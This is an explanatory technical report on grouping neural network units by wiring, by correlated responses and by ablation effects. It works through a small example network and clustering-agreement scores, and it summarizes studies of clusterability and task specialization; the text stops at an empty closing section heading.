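# Clustering neural network units by connectivity and by function: where the groupings disagree and why

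## What does it mean to group units by wiring or by function?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small components called units. Clustering the units means sorting them into groups whose members belong together in some respect, usually in the hope of describing a large network as a manageable number of parts. Neuroscientists do the same with nerve cells and brain regions. Two units might belong together because they connect to the same neighbours, because they respond to the same inputs, or because removing either one damages the network in the same way. These criteria can produce different groupings of the same network.

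### Units, weights and ablation

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and uses layers of units to compute another list, such as a score for each digit the image might show. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually with a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Here, a channel in an image network also counts as a unit. A channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it has one activation per position.

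A network's weights are its connections, and they stay fixed once training ends, while its activations change with every input. An analyst can therefore read the weights without running the network, but any statement about activations depends on which inputs the analyst chose.

Ablation means removing a unit or group of units to see what gets worse. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. Other versions replace it with the unit's average activation, or with its activation on a different input. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used the last version on six language models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. For each of 46 tasks, they picked out the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and replaced their activations with the values from a slightly altered problem (say, 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15). Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks of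 the same broad kind, and by 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. Replacing the activations with zeros or averages gave similar results.

The list of performance changes that a unit's removal causes, one for each task or output, is its ablation profile.

### Three groupings

A partition assigns every unit to exactly one group. The neuron sets of Han and colleagues are not a partition, because one neuron can matter for several tasks and most neurons are in none of the sets. The comparisons below mostly concern partitions, of which there are three kinds.

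Grouping units by wiring uses only the connections between them. The analyst builds a weight graph, whose nodes are the units and whose edges are the connections, usually weighted by the absolute size of each weight. The analyst then looks for groups with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them. Networks that divide well this way have structural modularity. Several algorithms can find such groups, but they do not all use the same definition of a good division.

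A response-based grouping puts two units together if their activations rise and fall together across inputs, regardless of their weights. This similarity is usually measured by correlation. An effect-based grouping puts two units together if changing or removing them alters the output or the loss (the error that training reduces) in similar ways. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the first grouping "upstream" and the second "downstream", and found little agreement between the two in small image classifiers.

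Recording activity is easier than removing parts one by one, which makes responses a convenient substitute for effects. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe this substitution as ordinary practice in neuroscience, where researchers look for selectivity, meaning that a neuron responds more to one function than to another. The accepted standard of proof, however, is a double dissociation: removing group A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while removing group B does the reverse. Selectivity shows that two tasks activate different units, but not whether either task needs them.

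Authors use the word "functional" for both sides of this difference, which makes it easy to miss. Lange and colleagues speak of "functional similarity" for upstream and downstream measures alike. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) studies recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves from one time step to the next. It computes structural modularity from the weight matrix and functional modularity from the matrix of correlations, so "functional" there refers to responses. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) uses the word for effects. It defines the "functional contribution" of a component, which is a single weight rather than a unit, as the squared change in the output when that component is set to zero. Han and colleagues also mean effects when they write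 about functional organization.

The rest of this report uses the names wiring-based, response-based and effect-based for the three groupings. It uses "functional" only in two set phrases. Functional specialization means that different groups carry out different sub-tasks, and functional connectivity is the neuroscientists' term for statistical dependence between the activities of neurons or regions.

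### A network of four units

Grouping units by their responses can give a different partition from grouping them by their effects, even without noise or measurement error, as a small network shows. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are always positive and vary independently, followed by four ReLU units and two outputs. Units h1 and h2 each receive only x1, and units h3 and h4 each receive only x2, all with a weight of 1. Because the inputs are positive, the ReLU passes them on unchanged, so h1 = h2 = x1 and h3 = h4 = x2. The outputs are y1 = h1 + h3 and y2 = h2 + h4.

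| Unit | Activation | Drop in y1 if the unit goes to zero | Drop in y2 if the unit goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 | x1 | 0 |
| h2 | x1 | 0 | x1 |
| h3 | x2 | x2 | 0 |
| h4 | x2 | 0 | x2 |

The second column gives the response-based grouping. Units 1 and 2 have identical activations on every input, as do units 3 and 4, and neither unit in the first pair is correlated with either unit in the second. The partition is therefore {1,2},{3,4}.

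The last two columns are the ablation profiles. Removing unit 1 or unit 3 lowers y1 and leaves y2 unchanged, and removing unit 2 or unit 4 does the opposite, so the effect-based partition is {1,3},{2,4}. These groups also show a double dissociation, since removing units 1 and 3 together reduces y1 to zero and leaves y2 intact, and removing units 2 and 4 does the reverse. Removing the response group {1,2} takes x1 out of both outputs and leaves each equal to x2. The effect grouping depends on measuring the two outputs separately. If only the total error were recorded, removing unit 1 would increase it exactly as much as removing unit 2.

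The two inputs, four units and two outputs make eight nodes. The eight connections between them all have weight 1 and form a single ring: x1, h1, y1, h3, x2, h4, y2, h2 and back to x1. There are four ways to split this ring into two connected halves of four nodes, and each cuts two connections. Two of these splits put unit 1 with unit 2, and the other two put it with unit 3, so the weight graph as a whole does not favour either grouping. Clustering by incoming weights alone would give the response grouping, and clustering by outgoing weights alone would give the effect grouping.

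One can describe the network as one part that carries x1 to both outputs and another that carries x2 to both outputs, or as one part that computes y1 and another that computes y2. Both descriptions are true, but someone who wants to disable y1 without affecting y2 needs the second.

How units are grouped matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks compute from their internals, because explaining a network part by part requires first choosing the parts. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list "finding a suitable unit of analysis" among the main technical obstacles to understanding very large models. Even the decision to build the parts out of whole units can determine the result. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks, using a smooth activation function (tanh) in place of the ReLU. They tried to separate two of the tasks by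 assigning units to one or the other and ablating each set, but their index of double dissociation was 0.00. When they first rotated the space of activations, so that the parts were sets of directions (subspaces) instead of sets of units, the index rose to 0.37 in the same kind of network.

### Measuring agreement between partitions

Two partitions of four units are easy to compare by eye, but comparing partitions of a layer with several hundred units requires a score. Studies that compare groupings do not all use the same score.

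The adjusted Rand index is computed from pairs of units. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs that are together in both partitions or apart in both. The four units form six pairs. No pair is together in both partitions, and two pairs (1 with 4, and 2 with 3) are apart in both, so the Rand index is 2/6, or 1/3.

That number means little until one knows what chance would give. Following the standard correction, as Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, set it out, one keeps the group sizes fixed, shuffles the units among the groups, and takes the average. Four units divide into two pairs in only three ways. A random division therefore reproduces the response grouping one time in three, for a Rand index of 1, and crosses it two times in three, for a Rand index of 1/3. The average is 5/9. The adjusted index is the excess over chance as a share of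 the largest possible excess:

(1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = −0.5

On this scale, 1 means identical partitions, 0 means as much agreement as random partitions of the same sizes show on average, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Chacón and Rastrojo (2020), in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*, proved that the index cannot fall below −1/2, so the example has the lowest possible value. As an example of a high value, Han and colleagues report 0.78 when they compare a clustering of their 46 tasks with the four domains that cognitive scientists would sort them into. That figure compares groupings of tasks and does not measure how well two groupings of units agree.

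Normalized mutual information instead measures how much knowing a unit's group in the first partition helps in guessing its group in the second. The mutual information is a sum over all pairs of a group from one partition and a group from the other. Each term is the share of units in both groups, multiplied by the logarithm of that share divided by the product of the two groups' own shares. In the example, each pair has one of the four units in common, a share of 1/4, and each group holds half the units, so every logarithm is log((1/4) / (1/2 × 1/2)) = log 1 = 0, and the mutual information is 0. Dividing by the average entropy of the two partitions (the uncertainty about a unit's group before one knows anything) gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the partitions are identical. Here the score is 0, because knowing that a unit belongs to {1,2} doesn't help in guessing whether it belongs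 to {1,3} or {2,4}.

Gates, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *On comparing clusterings*, proposed a third measure, element-centric similarity, which scores each unit separately and then averages the scores. For plain partitions, a total weight of one is spread evenly over the members of a unit's group, including the unit itself. This is done in both partitions, and the unit's score is the amount of weight that overlaps. Unit 1's weight is split equally between itself and unit 2 in the response grouping, and between itself and unit 3 in the effect grouping, so half of it overlaps. The same is true of the other three units, so the average is 0.5. Identical partitions score 1, and no pair of partitions can score exactly 0, because a unit always shares a group with itself.

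So the same disagreement gets −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The table lists these values with a few other comparisons, all calculated from the same formulas.

| Comparison | Adjusted Rand index | Normalized mutual information | Element-centric similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response grouping with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response grouping with effect grouping | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Response grouping with a random division into two pairs, on average | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
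| Response grouping with four groups of one unit each | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Response grouping with effect grouping, every unit copied 100 times | −0.003 | 0 | 0.5 |

The response and effect groupings are unrelated, not opposites as the −0.5 might suggest. In the last row, which has 400 units, the adjusted Rand index is almost exactly its chance value. With only four units, groupings that cross score worse than chance because one random division in three is a perfect match.

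The fourth row shows a known fault of normalized mutual information. A partition that puts every unit in its own group scores 0.67 against the response grouping, even though it groups nothing. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace this to terms that the usual formula drops. They note that random groupings also score above zero on average, as in the third row. Gates and colleagues saw the same bias in a larger comparison, between 1,024 items in 32 equal groups and random groupings of the same items. Normalized mutual information rose with the number of random groups. Gates and colleagues' own measure fell, as it should, but it does not reach zero for random groupings either.

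A score of 0.4 can therefore mean real agreement on one measure and roughly chance agreement on another, so readers need to see the chance value next to it. The adjusted Rand index sets zero at the score expected by chance, but what counts as chance depends on the random model used. Gates and Ahn note that the usual correction holds the group sizes fixed, while common clustering methods such as k-means fix only the number of groups and let the sizes vary. They show that a different random model can change which pairs of groupings look most alike.

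## How are units grouped from the weights alone?

Grouping units from the weights alone means using the connections between pairs of units to divide the units into groups. One way is to cut the network where its connections are weakest, which keeps strongly connected units together. Another is to group units that connect to the same neighbours, whether or not they connect to one another. Both depend on the sizes of the weights, which in a ReLU network can vary greatly without changing what the network computes.

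### Cutting the weight graph

Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), gives a full account of the cutting approach, which he and several colleagues had been developing since 2020. The method starts from the weight graph, which here also includes the input pixels and output scores as nodes and excludes any unit whose weights are all zero. A symmetric matrix A holds the absolute values of the weights, so A_ij = A_ji, and has zeros where two nodes have no connection. The method leaves out biases, the constants that units add to their sums.

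In an image network with channels, two channels connect through a small grid of weights, and Filan uses the sum of the absolute values in that grid as the edge weight. These graphs omit the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

The next ingredient is a score for partitions. A node's degree d_i is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees, and W(X, rest) is the weight of the edges that lead out of the group. The normalized cut of a partition into k groups is

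ncut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

Filan interprets this number in terms of probability. If we pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of the edges attached to its units, with heavier edges proportionally more likely, the probability that the edge leads out of the group is the normalized cut divided by k. A score of 6 with 12 groups therefore means that, on average, half of a group's edge weight leads to other groups.

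Nobody knows an efficient way to find the partition with the lowest normalized cut, so Filan uses spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. Let D be the diagonal matrix of degrees. The Laplacian is L = D − A, and its normalized form is

L_norm = D⁻¹L = I − D⁻¹A

Multiplying a list of node values by this matrix gives, for each node, the difference between its own value and the weighted average of its neighbours' values. These differences are small for an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue, so its values change little across strong connections and can change more across weak ones. If the graph consists of k pieces with no edges between them, the k smallest eigenvalues are zero, and the matching eigenvectors can be chosen to be constant on each piece.

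The algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each node's values in them as its k coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups these points into k clusters. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps.

Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, whether or not the network has any. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, raise this objection to graph partitioning in general and prefer methods that can also report that a network does not divide. These methods often use the modularity score:

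Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − d_i d_j / 2m), summed over pairs of nodes in the same group

Here m is the total edge weight, and d_i d_j / 2m is the expected weight between nodes i and j if edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree. Q therefore includes a comparison with chance, which the normalized cut lacks. Filan makes that comparison separately by also clustering random networks.

### How clusterable are trained networks?

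Filan measured clusterability in absolute and relative terms. A network is more clusterable in absolute terms if its normalized cut is lower. It is clusterable in relative terms if its normalized cut is lower than those of copies whose weights he shuffled at random within each layer. Shuffling preserves the number of zeros and the distribution of weight sizes but destroys the arrangement of the weights.

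His main test networks were fully connected, with four hidden layers of 256 units, and classified small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). He trained some with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each step. After training, he pruned the networks by setting the smallest weights to zero until 90% of the weights were zero. With 12 clusters, networks with random initial weights scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so roughly 85% to 87% of the average cluster's edge weight went to other clusters. Training lowered the score in every condition except the one that combined pruning with L1 regularization, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

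Filan also compared each pruned network with 320 shuffled copies of itself, for several numbers of clusters. The table gives his results for ten clusters, with ten networks in each row. The last two columns show his normalized cuts divided by ten.

| Data | Dropout | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Weight leaving the average cluster | Same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 71% | 74% |
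| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 67% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 9 of 10 | 70% | 73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 65% | 73% |

With four, seven and ten clusters, the trained network was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions in 116 of 120 tests. With two clusters, this was true in none of 40 tests. The effect is reliable but small. Even in the most clusterable condition, about two thirds of the weight attached to a typical cluster goes to other clusters, so the clusters are far from being separate modules.

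Dropout lowered the normalized cut and widened the gap to the shuffled copies. Pruning also lowered the normalized cut of the fully connected networks, making them more clusterable, and deleting weights was not the only reason. Copies in which Filan shuffled only the surviving weights among the surviving connections scored lower than copies with all entries shuffled, so the pattern of surviving connections was itself clusterable. The trained networks scored lower still. Penalties on weight size had less consistent effects. With a penalty on squared weights (L2), some networks had a normalized cut near zero because a few units had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan retrained these networks until the score was clearly above zero, so the L2 results leave out some of the runs.

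Networks seem to become clusterable when they learn, not merely when they are trained. On 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn, none of 20 networks was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled versions, and 1,000 passes through the data did not change that. With only 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. With dropout, which mostly prevented memorization, six of ten were more clusterable.

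Attempts to predict which data produce clusters went less well. Filan expected a network to be more clusterable if different regions could work on different kinds of input, so he mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines. He predicted a lower normalized cut for the mixture than for either dataset alone, but the result was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Another experiment used images of two digits side by side. Networks trained to add the digits were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves than networks trained on pairs that always matched, but they were not more clusterable in absolute terms.

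The results for convolutional networks were mixed too. Pruning did not increase the relative clusterability of a small network with three convolutional layers. A larger network trained on small colour photographs was more clusterable than its shuffled versions only after pruning, and only when trained with dropout, with or without an L2 penalty. Six standard networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, were all more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

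Aswani and Sethi (2020), in *Activation Functions*, applied the method to eight fully connected networks trained on the same two image sets, clustering each into four groups. Networks with sigmoid units, which map any sum smoothly into the range from 0 to 1, scored lower than ReLU networks in all four comparisons (2.10 against 2.37 on MNIST without dropout, for example). They trained one network per condition and give no shuffled baseline, so the difference could come from the spread of weight sizes alone. They also replaced each weight with the correlation between the activations of the two units it joins. Without pruning, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the resulting graph drops the weights and keeps only the order of the layers. Its clusters are then closer to a grouping by response than by wiring.

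*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers up to ImageNet scale as often highly clusterable. It also describes them as locally specialized, a claim that requires testing what the clusters do.

### Grouping units with similar connections

Units in the same layer of a standard network never connect to each other. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) argued in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* that this is a reason not to look for densely linked groups, although almost every method for finding communities in networks assumes more links within a group than between groups. They instead grouped the units of each layer by the similarity of their connections to the layers before and after.

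Their method first turns weights into yes-or-no connections. A connection counts if its absolute weight reaches a threshold ξ, and otherwise it does not. For one layer, A_ik then records whether unit i of the previous layer connects to unit k, and B_kj whether unit k connects to unit j of the next layer. The method assumes that the layer contains several groups c, each with three sets of numbers:

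- π_c, the share of the layer's units that belong to the group
- τ_c,i, the probability that a connection into the group comes from unit i of the previous layer
- τ′_c,j, the probability that a connection out of the group goes to unit j of the next layer

Given these numbers, the probability that unit k belongs to group c is proportional to

π_c × Π_i (τ_c,i)^A_ik × Π_j (τ′_c,j)^B_kj

A unit therefore probably belongs to a group if its connections go where that group's connections usually go. The three sets of numbers also depend on which units are in the group, so the expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between estimating the memberships and the numbers. Watanabe and colleagues ran 200 rounds from each of ten random starts, kept the most likely result, and assigned each unit to its most probable group.

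One test of the method trained a single network with 45 units per layer on combined data generated by three separate small networks, each with 15 units per layer. The method recovered the three parts. Further tests added up to ten bundles of links between the three generating networks. The method recovered the groups almost correctly with up to seven bundles, but with eight or more, groups in the same layer tended to share too many neighbours to separate. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the basic test with two hidden layers instead of one and again found groups that matched the three independent networks.

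To compute a modularity score, Q, Watanabe and colleagues built a different graph, in which the link between two units is weighted by the number of neighbours they share. In the synthetic data, networks with a higher Q usually made smaller errors on new data, with correlations as strong as −0.61. In a network trained on statistics of Japanese municipalities, the correlation was −0.03, so a higher Q did not indicate smaller errors there.

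Grouping units by similar connections can give different results from grouping them by dense links. Suppose half the units in a layer receive inputs 1 to 10 and the other half receive inputs 1 to 20. Watanabe's method can separate the halves because their patterns of connection differ. Filan's method favors clusters with few links between them, and separating the halves would cut the links from inputs 1 to 10 to one half or the other. Filan's clusters also usually contain units from several layers, since only units in different layers have direct links. Such a cluster may be a pathway through the network, whereas a group found by Watanabe's method is a set of units in one layer with similar connections.

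A recent study combines spectral clustering with similarity of connections. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, needed to detect groups in networks that they had trained with noisy units to encourage modularity. They take the list of weights coming into each unit, make every weight positive, and scale the list to unit length:

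w̃_ki = |w_ki| / √(Σ_i w_ki²)

The similarity of two units is the sum of the products of their scaled weights, which is 1 if their lists of incoming weights are proportional and 0 if they share no inputs. The matrix of similarities, S, replaces the adjacency matrix in the normalized Laplacian, I − D⁻¹S. The largest jump between neighbouring eigenvalues indicates the number of groups, so it need not be fixed in advance. For example, four nearly separate groups give four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. Qian and colleagues then apply k-means to the eigenvectors, as Filan does, but they treat one layer at a time and ignore its outgoing weights.

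### What rescaling does

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Scaling all of a hidden unit's incoming weights and its bias by c, and all of its outgoing weights by 1/c, therefore changes the unit's activations by a factor of c but leaves the next layer's input and the network's function the same. Each hidden unit can have its own c.

In the previous section's four-unit network, every weight was 1. Suppose we change the weights from the inputs to the units to a and the weights from the units to the outputs to b, with ab = 1. The outputs, the correlations between activations, and the damage from removing each unit all stay the same, so neither the response-based nor the effect-based grouping changes.

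The weight graph does change. Its total edge weight is 4a + 4b. The best balanced cut that keeps unit 1 with unit 2 severs two outgoing connections with total weight 2b and leaves each half with a volume of 4a + 4b. Its normalized cut is 2 × 2b/(4a + 4b) = b/(a + b). The best balanced cut that keeps unit 1 with unit 3 severs two incoming connections instead, and its normalized cut is a/(a + b). The table shows both cuts, with the modularity score Q extended to weighted edges.

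| a | b | Normalized cut, {1,2},{3,4} | Normalized cut, {1,3},{2,4} | Q, {1,2},{3,4} | Q, {1,3},{2,4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The response grouping fits the weight graph much better when a = 2, and the effect grouping fits it better by just as much when a = 0.5, even though both networks give the same outputs for every input.

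The spectral clustering partition changes accordingly. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue above zero is about 0.11, and its eigenvector is 1 on units 1 and 2 and −1 on units 3 and 4. Both outputs get 0 because each depends equally on the two halves. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, the positive values move to units 1 and 3. With equal weights, two eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 0.29 and any mixture of them is equally valid, so the partition depends on the details of the software. An L2 penalty pushes the example towards this tie because, when ab = 1, a² + b² is smallest at a = b = 1.

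Filan noticed the problem when he tried to make networks more clusterable by adding a penalty on the Laplacian's eigenvalues to the training loss. Rescaling units would have reduced the penalty without making the network more modular. He therefore rescaled every hidden unit after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias had a combined norm of √2, a value that suits a common weight initialization. With this rescaling, and after pruning, seven of ten small networks trained with the penalty were more clusterable than all their shuffles, compared with four of ten trained without it. Average test accuracy fell from 93% to 90%.

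Fixing a length makes the score definite, but the score still depends on the length chosen. In the example, the fixed length sets a = √2 and b = 1/√2, which gives normalized cuts of 1/3 for the response grouping and 2/3 for the effect grouping. Fixing the outgoing weights at √2 instead would swap these values.

Filan applied the rule only when training with the penalty. His other measurements on fully connected networks used the trained weights unchanged. The shuffled copies do not control for differences in scale between units, because shuffling a layer's weights also evens out those differences. Some of the gap between trained and shuffled networks could come from these differences instead of from groups in the wiring.

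Batch normalization standardizes each channel's values and then multiplies them by a learned factor. For networks that use it, he adjusted the edges to include both steps. This removes one source of arbitrary scale, but another remains, because one can still double the learned factor and any constant added with it and halve the next layer's weights.

Watanabe's networks used sigmoid units, for which doubling the summed input does not double the output, so this kind of rescaling would change what they compute. But the method does not correct for rescaling. With a threshold of 0.6, one of the values Watanabe and colleagues tried, a four-unit network with a = 2 and b = 0.5 loses all its outgoing connections, leaving only the incoming ones to group by. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, it loses the incoming connections instead, and the grouping switches to follow the outgoing ones.

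The method of Qian and colleagues scales each unit's incoming weights to unit length, which cancels any factor c. In the example it always returns {1,2},{3,4}. The same procedure on outgoing weights would always return {1,3},{2,4}. Normalizing removes the arbitrary scale, but the analyst still has to decide whether to use incoming or outgoing weights, or how much each should count.

Rescaling cannot create or remove a connection, so if a network consists of groups of units with no connections between them, those groups stay separate at every choice of scale. Watanabe's synthetic networks were nearly separated in this way, but Filan's image classifiers are far from it, with around two thirds of the weight leaving the average cluster.

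## How are units grouped by their responses and by the damage their removal causes?

Groupings based on activity or removal avoid the problem of arbitrary scale that affects the weight graph, but they depend on which inputs the analyst runs through the network. Groupings based on removal also depend on which units the analyst removes together and what replaces their activations.

### Correlated activations

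The simplest response-based method runs the network on a set of inputs, records the activations, and computes the correlation between every pair of units:

r_ij = Σ_x (a_i(x) − ā_i)(a_j(x) − ā_j) / √(Σ_x (a_i(x) − ā_i)² × Σ_x (a_j(x) − ā_j)²)

Here a_i(x) is unit i's activation on input x, and ā_i is its average over all inputs. A unit whose activation never changes has no defined correlation with any other unit, so the analyst has to leave it out.

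The correlations can then replace the weights as edges of a graph, which spectral clustering can divide as before. The analyst must first decide how to treat negative correlations. Two units with a correlation of −1 carry the same information, one rising as the other falls. Taking absolute values groups them together, while keeping the sign separates them.

The choice of inputs alone can determine how units are grouped by their responses. In the four-unit network, units 1 and 2 copy x1 and units 3 and 4 copy x2, so the correlation between units 1 and 3 is the correlation between x1 and x2 in the data. If the two inputs vary independently, this correlation is 0 and there are two groups. If x1 and x2 always rise and fall in proportion in the data, every correlation is 1 and there is one group. The weights are the same in both cases, and removing unit 1 or unit 3 still harms only y1.

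A group of units that are active together may also serve tasks other than the one used to identify it. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups features that are active together. These features are learned directions in a language model's activation space, not single units. Removing the groups for word translation left accuracy on other tasks high, but removing the groups for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62–73%.

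### Task variance

When a network performs several tasks, researchers can also measure which tasks each unit takes part in. Yang and colleagues (2019) did this in recurrent networks of 256 units trained on 20 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with animals. The network receives one or two stimuli, each a direction around a circle, through either of two sets of input units that represent two senses. It must not respond until a signal switches off, and in most tasks it must then respond in some direction. The correct direction is towards the stimulus in the "Go" tasks, opposite the stimulus in the "Anti" tasks, and towards the stronger of two stimuli in the decision tasks. Other tasks add a delay or require the network to judge whether two stimuli match. A separate input indicates the current task.

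The task variance of unit i in task A is

TV_i(A) = average over trials j and times t of [r_i(j,t) − r̄_i(t)]²

where r_i(j,t) is the unit's activity at time t of trial j, and r̄_i(t) is its average activity at that time over all trials. The trials cover the range of possible stimuli, and Yang and colleagues switched off the network's internal noise for this measurement. A high value means that the unit's activity depends on which stimulus the network received.

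Each unit then has a profile of 20 task variances, which Yang and colleagues divided by the largest of the 20. They dropped units with almost no variance in any task and grouped the rest with k-means. They tried every number of groups from 2 to 30 and kept the one with the highest average silhouette score. A unit's score is 1 − d_intra/d_inter, where d_intra is its average distance to the other units in its group and d_inter is its average distance to the units in the nearest other group. Their example network had about 15 groups, each active mainly in its own subset of tasks.

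Task variance measures how much a unit's activity varies across the stimuli in a task, not which stimuli it prefers. A unit that prefers leftward stimuli and one that prefers rightward stimuli can therefore have the same profile even though their activities are negatively correlated. For the same reason, units in the same cluster could have quite different incoming and outgoing weights. A unit that switches on for one task and stays at the same level for every stimulus has a task variance of zero, so the analysis leaves it out, although it might be necessary for distinguishing the tasks.

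To find out what the clusters do, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time, by setting their units' outgoing weights to zero, and tested the network on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialized for the Anti tasks, and two others each for decisions based on a single sense. Another was active both in decisions between simultaneous stimuli and in decisions that required remembering the first stimulus, so these two kinds of decision shared units.

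A closer test used two tasks in which stimuli arrive through both senses and the network must ignore one of them. To see how a unit divides its activity between tasks A and B, Yang and colleagues defined the fractional task variance:

FTV_i(A,B) = (TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)) / (TV_i(A) + TV_i(B))

The measure is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. Most units fell near one of these values. Removing the units specific to task A made the network fail that task and left the others intact. Removing the units specific to task B made it fail task B, completing a double dissociation. Removing the shared units impaired all the decision tasks.

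These lesions show that the groups, which were defined by their units' responses, matter for the tasks in which they are active. They don't show whether a different grouping would have produced damage more specific to particular tasks.

Later studies used similar lesions. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that removing one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In two of these tasks, the removal distorted the network's activity during the response but not while the stimulus was present. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* computed fractional task variance in 20 networks and, in one of them, silenced whole clusters by holding their firing rates at zero. It then measured the share of trials the network completed and its accuracy on those trials. A cluster's ablation profile can depend on the measure, since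 a network may complete fewer trials without choosing less accurately.

### Dependence on the activation function

To test when clusters appear, Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks that differed in activation function, architecture, initial weights, and the strength of two L1 penalties, one on weights and one on activity. The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30 and depended most on the activation function. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with tanh cut off below zero, had only two. The procedure always returns at least two clusters, so it cannot distinguish a network with two groups from one with none.

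Gating may confound this comparison. The tanh networks in it all had gated units, which control how much of their past activity they keep, because none of the simple recurrent networks with either tanh function learned all 20 tasks. But among ReLU and softplus networks, the choice between simple and gated units mattered much less than the choice of activation function, so gating is probably not the explanation.

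Yang and colleagues could not say why the activation function matters. Unlike ReLU, tanh takes negative values and flattens out for large inputs. Negative values alone can't explain the result, because tanh cut off at zero also produced few clusters. Flattening is the remaining candidate, but newer evidence complicates that explanation. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* found that ReLU and sigmoid networks went through similar patterns of activity on two simple tasks, while tanh networks differed from both, even though sigmoid units also flatten out. That study compared the activity paths of whole populations of units, so it bears on clusters only indirectly.

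Saha and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own networks, where 74% of softplus units and 30% of tanh units specialized in one of two unrelated tasks. However, rotating the activation space revealed separable parts in the tanh networks too.

The order of training also affects how units group. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the tasks one after another, using a method that protects the weights important for earlier tasks, most units took part about equally in the two tasks that require ignoring one sense. The groups of specialized units were much smaller than with mixed training.

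### Ablation profiles

To group units by effect, the analyst removes each unit in turn, collects the ablation profiles as rows of a table, and clusters the rows.

The profile can depend on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Suppose the activation has mean μ and variance σ², and the unit feeds an output through a weight w. Setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) causes a mean squared change in the output of w²(μ² + σ²), while setting it to its mean (mean ablation) causes a mean squared change of w²σ². Zero ablation therefore includes the effect of the unit's average activation, which mean ablation leaves out.

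In the four-unit network, let x1 vary evenly between 9 and 11 and x2 between 0 and 2, so that both have a variance of 1/3. The table shows the average squared change in each output.

| Unit removed | Set to zero: y1 | Set to zero: y2 | Set to average: y1 | Set to average: y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 100.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 100.3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| h3 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| h4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

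With mean ablation, k-means with two groups divides the profiles into {1,3},{2,4}, as expected. With zero ablation, the best division puts unit 1 (or, equally well, unit 2) alone and groups the other three, because the large numbers outweigh the small ones. Scaling every profile to unit length, as Qian and colleagues did with incoming weights, restores {1,3},{2,4}. But then a unit whose removal hardly matters, and whose profile may be mostly noise, counts as much as one whose removal does severe damage.

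### Activity and ablation in the same network

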